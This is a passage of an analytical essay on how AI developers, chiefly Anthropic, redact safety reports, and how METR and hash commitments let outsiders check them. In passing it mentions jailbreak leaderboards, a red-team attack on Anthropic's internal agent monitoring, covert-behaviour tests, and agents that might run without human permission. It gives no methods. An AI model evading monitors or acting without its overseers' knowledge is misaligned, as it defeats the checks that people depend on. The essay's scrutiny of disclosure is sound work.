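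Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses with each other, which comes closer to filling that gap. But Google is a founding member, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed against attacks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood. Outsiders can't tell whether other members withheld something that would have helped or Google didn't act on what it received. The agreement also leaves out non-member developers, independent researchers, and the many companies that use members' models.

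Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the agreement sets no deadlines, and neither Google nor Meta signed it. The United States and China also did not join. A jailbreak that testers discover before anyone misuses it might not count as a serious incident.

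FAR.AI published its leaderboard's overall results and general classes of attack, and gave the affected companies the full transcripts. Timm and colleagues offer the unredacted report on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. A small company that runs Grok or Gemini in its own product isn't on that list. It can learn from the leaderboard that its model is easy to jailbreak, but it can't get the transcripts that would help it decide which requests to filter.

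## What laboratories redact and who can check it

Under graded disclosure, a developer can withhold part of a report if an independent reader sees the full text and can object publicly. The fullest public record of how this works comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Since 2025, its staff have read unpublished Anthropic documents and described in general terms what Anthropic redacted from the public versions. METR has also seen private material from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but has revealed less about what those companies withheld.

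### Two reports on sabotage

In the earliest case, Anthropic published a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic cut technical details about its data filtering, training methods, differences between model generations, and internal research progress. It marked every cut in the text, so readers could be confident that the rest was complete.

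Anthropic said it redacted parts of the report to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR found the redactions justified on balance. It considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

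Anthropic's redactions included some evidence that METR needed to judge what Opus 4 could do, namely evidence that the model was not dramatically more capable than an earlier one. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of estimate METR had seen, without giving the figures. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

METR also found a mistake by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and its training. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, and by the time of its review it had interviewed only one employee to check them.

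In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of them and public safety for the fifth. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth.

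METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with few drawbacks. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Some of the more useful facts were in neither version of the report. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and learned from the answers that one test of covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's score. It also learned that an automatic check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. METR published these findings in its review, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them in the report.

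### Evidence left out without a mark

A developer can withhold evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions. But Anthropic's section relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

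METR was harsher about this section than about either sabotage report. In its summary of the review, METR said the published evidence was not enough to establish the conclusion and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

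The number of marked redactions is a poor guide to how much readers can check. Five marked redactions made little difference to METR in March, but in May it was unconvinced by a section that had no marked redactions.

Public and private versions can also differ in emphasis. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than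 two".

The figures 1.97 and 2 are almost identical as measurements, so Anthropic's public statement was not false. But people who read only the public version could not know that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This useful correction came late, on 5 November, more than two months after the risk report was published.

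This is good evidence that an outside reader can help, because only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. Readers without that help have to guess. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing a lot of information it did not have to, some of it alarming, but his praise assumed that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### The November 2026 assessment

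Redaction mattered most in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on the same day as its review of the August report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

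METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public evidence. The main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only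 these numbers could not rule out a very small acceleration.

METR's conclusion also relied on material that the public can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, including training metrics, the computing power used for training in each field, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. He regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

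On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

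Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from giving the committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December. His argument is strong, because the stated danger is that other AI developers will learn from the text, and a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI. Anthropic could still object that each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

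### What other companies hold back

Outsiders know much less about redactions at other companies. In an online comment about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed three things METR had removed from the published version: details of a checklist like the one Anthropic later completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. The list doesn't include reasons for the cuts.

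METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

That assurance is weaker than it sounds because each company could redact or anonymise any of its non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it acknowledged was subjective. Companies had several interesting supporting details removed without any note in the text. Readers can therefore learn from the statement that METR's conclusions would have been the same, but not what Google or Meta withheld.

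The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing unfavourable findings. xAI is not among the four, and METR's list of companies with which it has piloted risk assessments includes Amazon but not xAI. There is no comparable public account of what xAI redacts.

Anthropic has the longest record of documented redactions partly because it marks its cuts and lets an outsider discuss them. A company that publishes a short summary and shows nobody the rest could withhold far more with no redactions on record.

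### Why developers redact

The documented redactions can be sorted by the reasons that Anthropic or METR gave for them.

| Reason | Documented cases | Could the text describe attack methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or public safety | One of the five passages from March 2026; an unspecified part of the 2025 cuts | Possibly |
| Security of the developer's operations | The same March passage, in METR's view | Possibly |
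| Competition | The other four March passages; an unspecified part of the 2025 cuts | Unlikely |
| Speeding up other developers' research | Most of the key evidence in the November 2026 assessment | Unlikely |
| Privacy | None | Not applicable |
| No published reason | The GPT-5 evaluation; the four-company report | Unlikely for GPT-5, unknown for the other |

The answers in the last column are inferences from brief descriptions, since the redacted text is secret. Even so, at most one of the five passages from March is likely to concern attack methods. The 2025 redactions were about training and research, and METR said they were sensitive mainly because the information would benefit competitors. The clearest exception comes from an exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic received the full 26-page report and some METR staff received a redacted one, according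 to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*.

Laboratories may withhold attack methods more often than this count shows. Most of METR's reviews concern sabotage by the model or the speed of research, so they would contain few jailbreaks anyway. Developers usually leave prompts out of the red-team sections of system cards without marking the omission, as in Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs tests. Nobody outside the company can count these omissions.

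Developers often justify secrecy by saying that disclosure could help attackers, but that danger can explain only a small share of the documented redactions. The largest redaction on record was meant to keep information from rival developers.

Competition and the speed of AI research are hard to separate as reasons for redaction. White gave both for the same material, calling it highly commercially sensitive and likely to accelerate other developers. Knowledge that helps a rival train models faster threatens Anthropic's business, and it is also an information hazard for everyone if AI is already advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, likewise acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them on both grounds. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing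 it.

Hiding information from rivals also hurts safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies learn about one another's work mainly through publication, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Researchers at AI companies told Cotra that they read other companies' system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. Cotra thinks more detailed documents would help these researchers more.

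This is some of the most direct evidence that defenders read system cards, although it is second-hand and comes from someone who favours more disclosure. The people who would learn most from a redacted safety method work for the companies that Anthropic wants to keep it from. Details of how to train models faster are different, because a rival could use them to build more capable models without making them safer.

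### How a hash fixes a hidden text

A developer that withholds a text can publish its hash, a short string calculated from the whole text, to prove later that the text hasn't changed. The same text always produces the same hash, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct an unknown text from its hash, or to find two different texts with the same hash. For a well-designed hash of *n* bits, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts. Anthropic uses a 512-bit hash, which would require about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

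Anthropic publishes hashes of the details of software flaws that its Claude models find. It released some in April 2026 with its claims about Mythos Preview, and by 2 November its public ledger contained 7,349 entries. Before Anthropic tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Once it has reported the flaw, it adds the date of discovery and the severity ratings. It names the program and the type of flaw when the private disclosure period ends. Anyone can then hash the published details and compare the result with the earlier hash. A match shows that the details are the ones Anthropic originally committed to.

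This works only if outsiders can't guess the hidden text. If a hash covered only the name of one of 10,000 programs, an attacker could hash all 10,000 names and see which one matched. A developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and later publishing the string along with the text.

A hash can show that a statement hasn't changed, even if the statement is false. Anthropic paid outside security firms to check whether the flaws its models found were real. By November the firms had examined 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and judged 94.2% of those 6,376 valid. Anthropic had reported another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, and warned that they might include false alarms. The ledger uses the same kind of hash for all findings, whether or not a firm has reviewed them.

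The dates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger could prove only that a hash existed by the day of the copy.

A dishonest company could also commit to many texts and reveal only the flattering ones. To appear to have predicted ten yes-or-no events, for example, it could publish hashes of all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later reveal the correct one. A complete public list makes this trick obvious because the other 1,023 entries stay visible. Anthropic's ledger has this protection, since withdrawn entries keep their hashes and a label. But nobody can tell from a withdrawn hash what the finding was or why Anthropic dropped it, and findings that Anthropic never listed leave no trace.

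Hashes also did not prevent the mismatch that Garrity found between Anthropic's ledger and its summary page.

### Combining hashes with outside review

A reader can check a hash without trusting anyone's opinion, but learns nothing about the text while it is secret. As an outside reviewer, METR could tell readers that four of the five March passages were commercially sensitive and that none of them mattered much, though those readers had to trust METR.

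The two methods could work together. If Anthropic published a hash of the unredacted November assessment, METR could confirm that the hash matched the text METR had written. A parliamentary committee that later received a confidential copy could check that nobody had shortened it. Anthropic could also hash each redacted passage separately, with its own random string, and release one passage when it was no longer sensitive without exposing the others. For a jailbreak, the developer could publish a hash of the full prompt with the system card, then publish the prompt itself once it had stopped working on every affected model.

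None of this would tell the public whether the redaction was justified in the meantime. That still depends on the reviewer.

### How independent the reviewer is

METR depends on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units developers use to measure use of their models. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. According to Brinsa, METR had sole control of the assessment's methods and conclusions.

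METR's control over publication has grown. In March 2026 Anthropic still had a general right to veto METR's review. Anthropic did not use it, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the new model's training differed from its predecessor's. The agreements for the four-company report gave the companies no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small edits after their comments.

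Anthropic still controlled the evidence and could refuse individual requests during the November assessment. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. More access has not led to more public evidence, since METR had to remove the most material in November, when it also had the most access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,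 to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

METR's record contradicts the harshest version of this criticism. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed the company's position on the warning threshold in November. It also published its original May review with the updated one and recommended the original, so Anthropic could not erase the criticism by correcting the report.

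In all four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion that the risk was low. This could be because the conclusion was correct or because METR was lenient, and outsiders can tell which only by examining the evidence. Cotra argues for publishing the evidence on similar grounds, saying that if evaluators explain what they relied on, other scientists can see which of them are competent and which are too friendly. Redaction therefore makes it harder to check the reviewer as well as the developer. Evaluators also withhold some of their own material. Cotra notes that METR's report on the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face left out METR's prompts and code.

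The most serious evidence about independence comes from METR itself. In the four-company report, it admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these compromises, but a reviewer that rarely contests redactions is a weak safeguard against unnecessary ones.

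Companies can also choose who tests their models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. This choice gives a developer some power over reviewers even if it never edits their reports, because a critical reviewer may lose access next time.

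A second reviewer with no ties to the company could test METR's judgment by reading the same unredacted text and deciding, separately from METR, which cuts were necessary. METR's social ties would matter less if the two largely agreed, but disagreement about many passages would give readers reason to doubt METR's assurances.

The text could also leak from a second reviewer. Attackers have already targeted METR. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.
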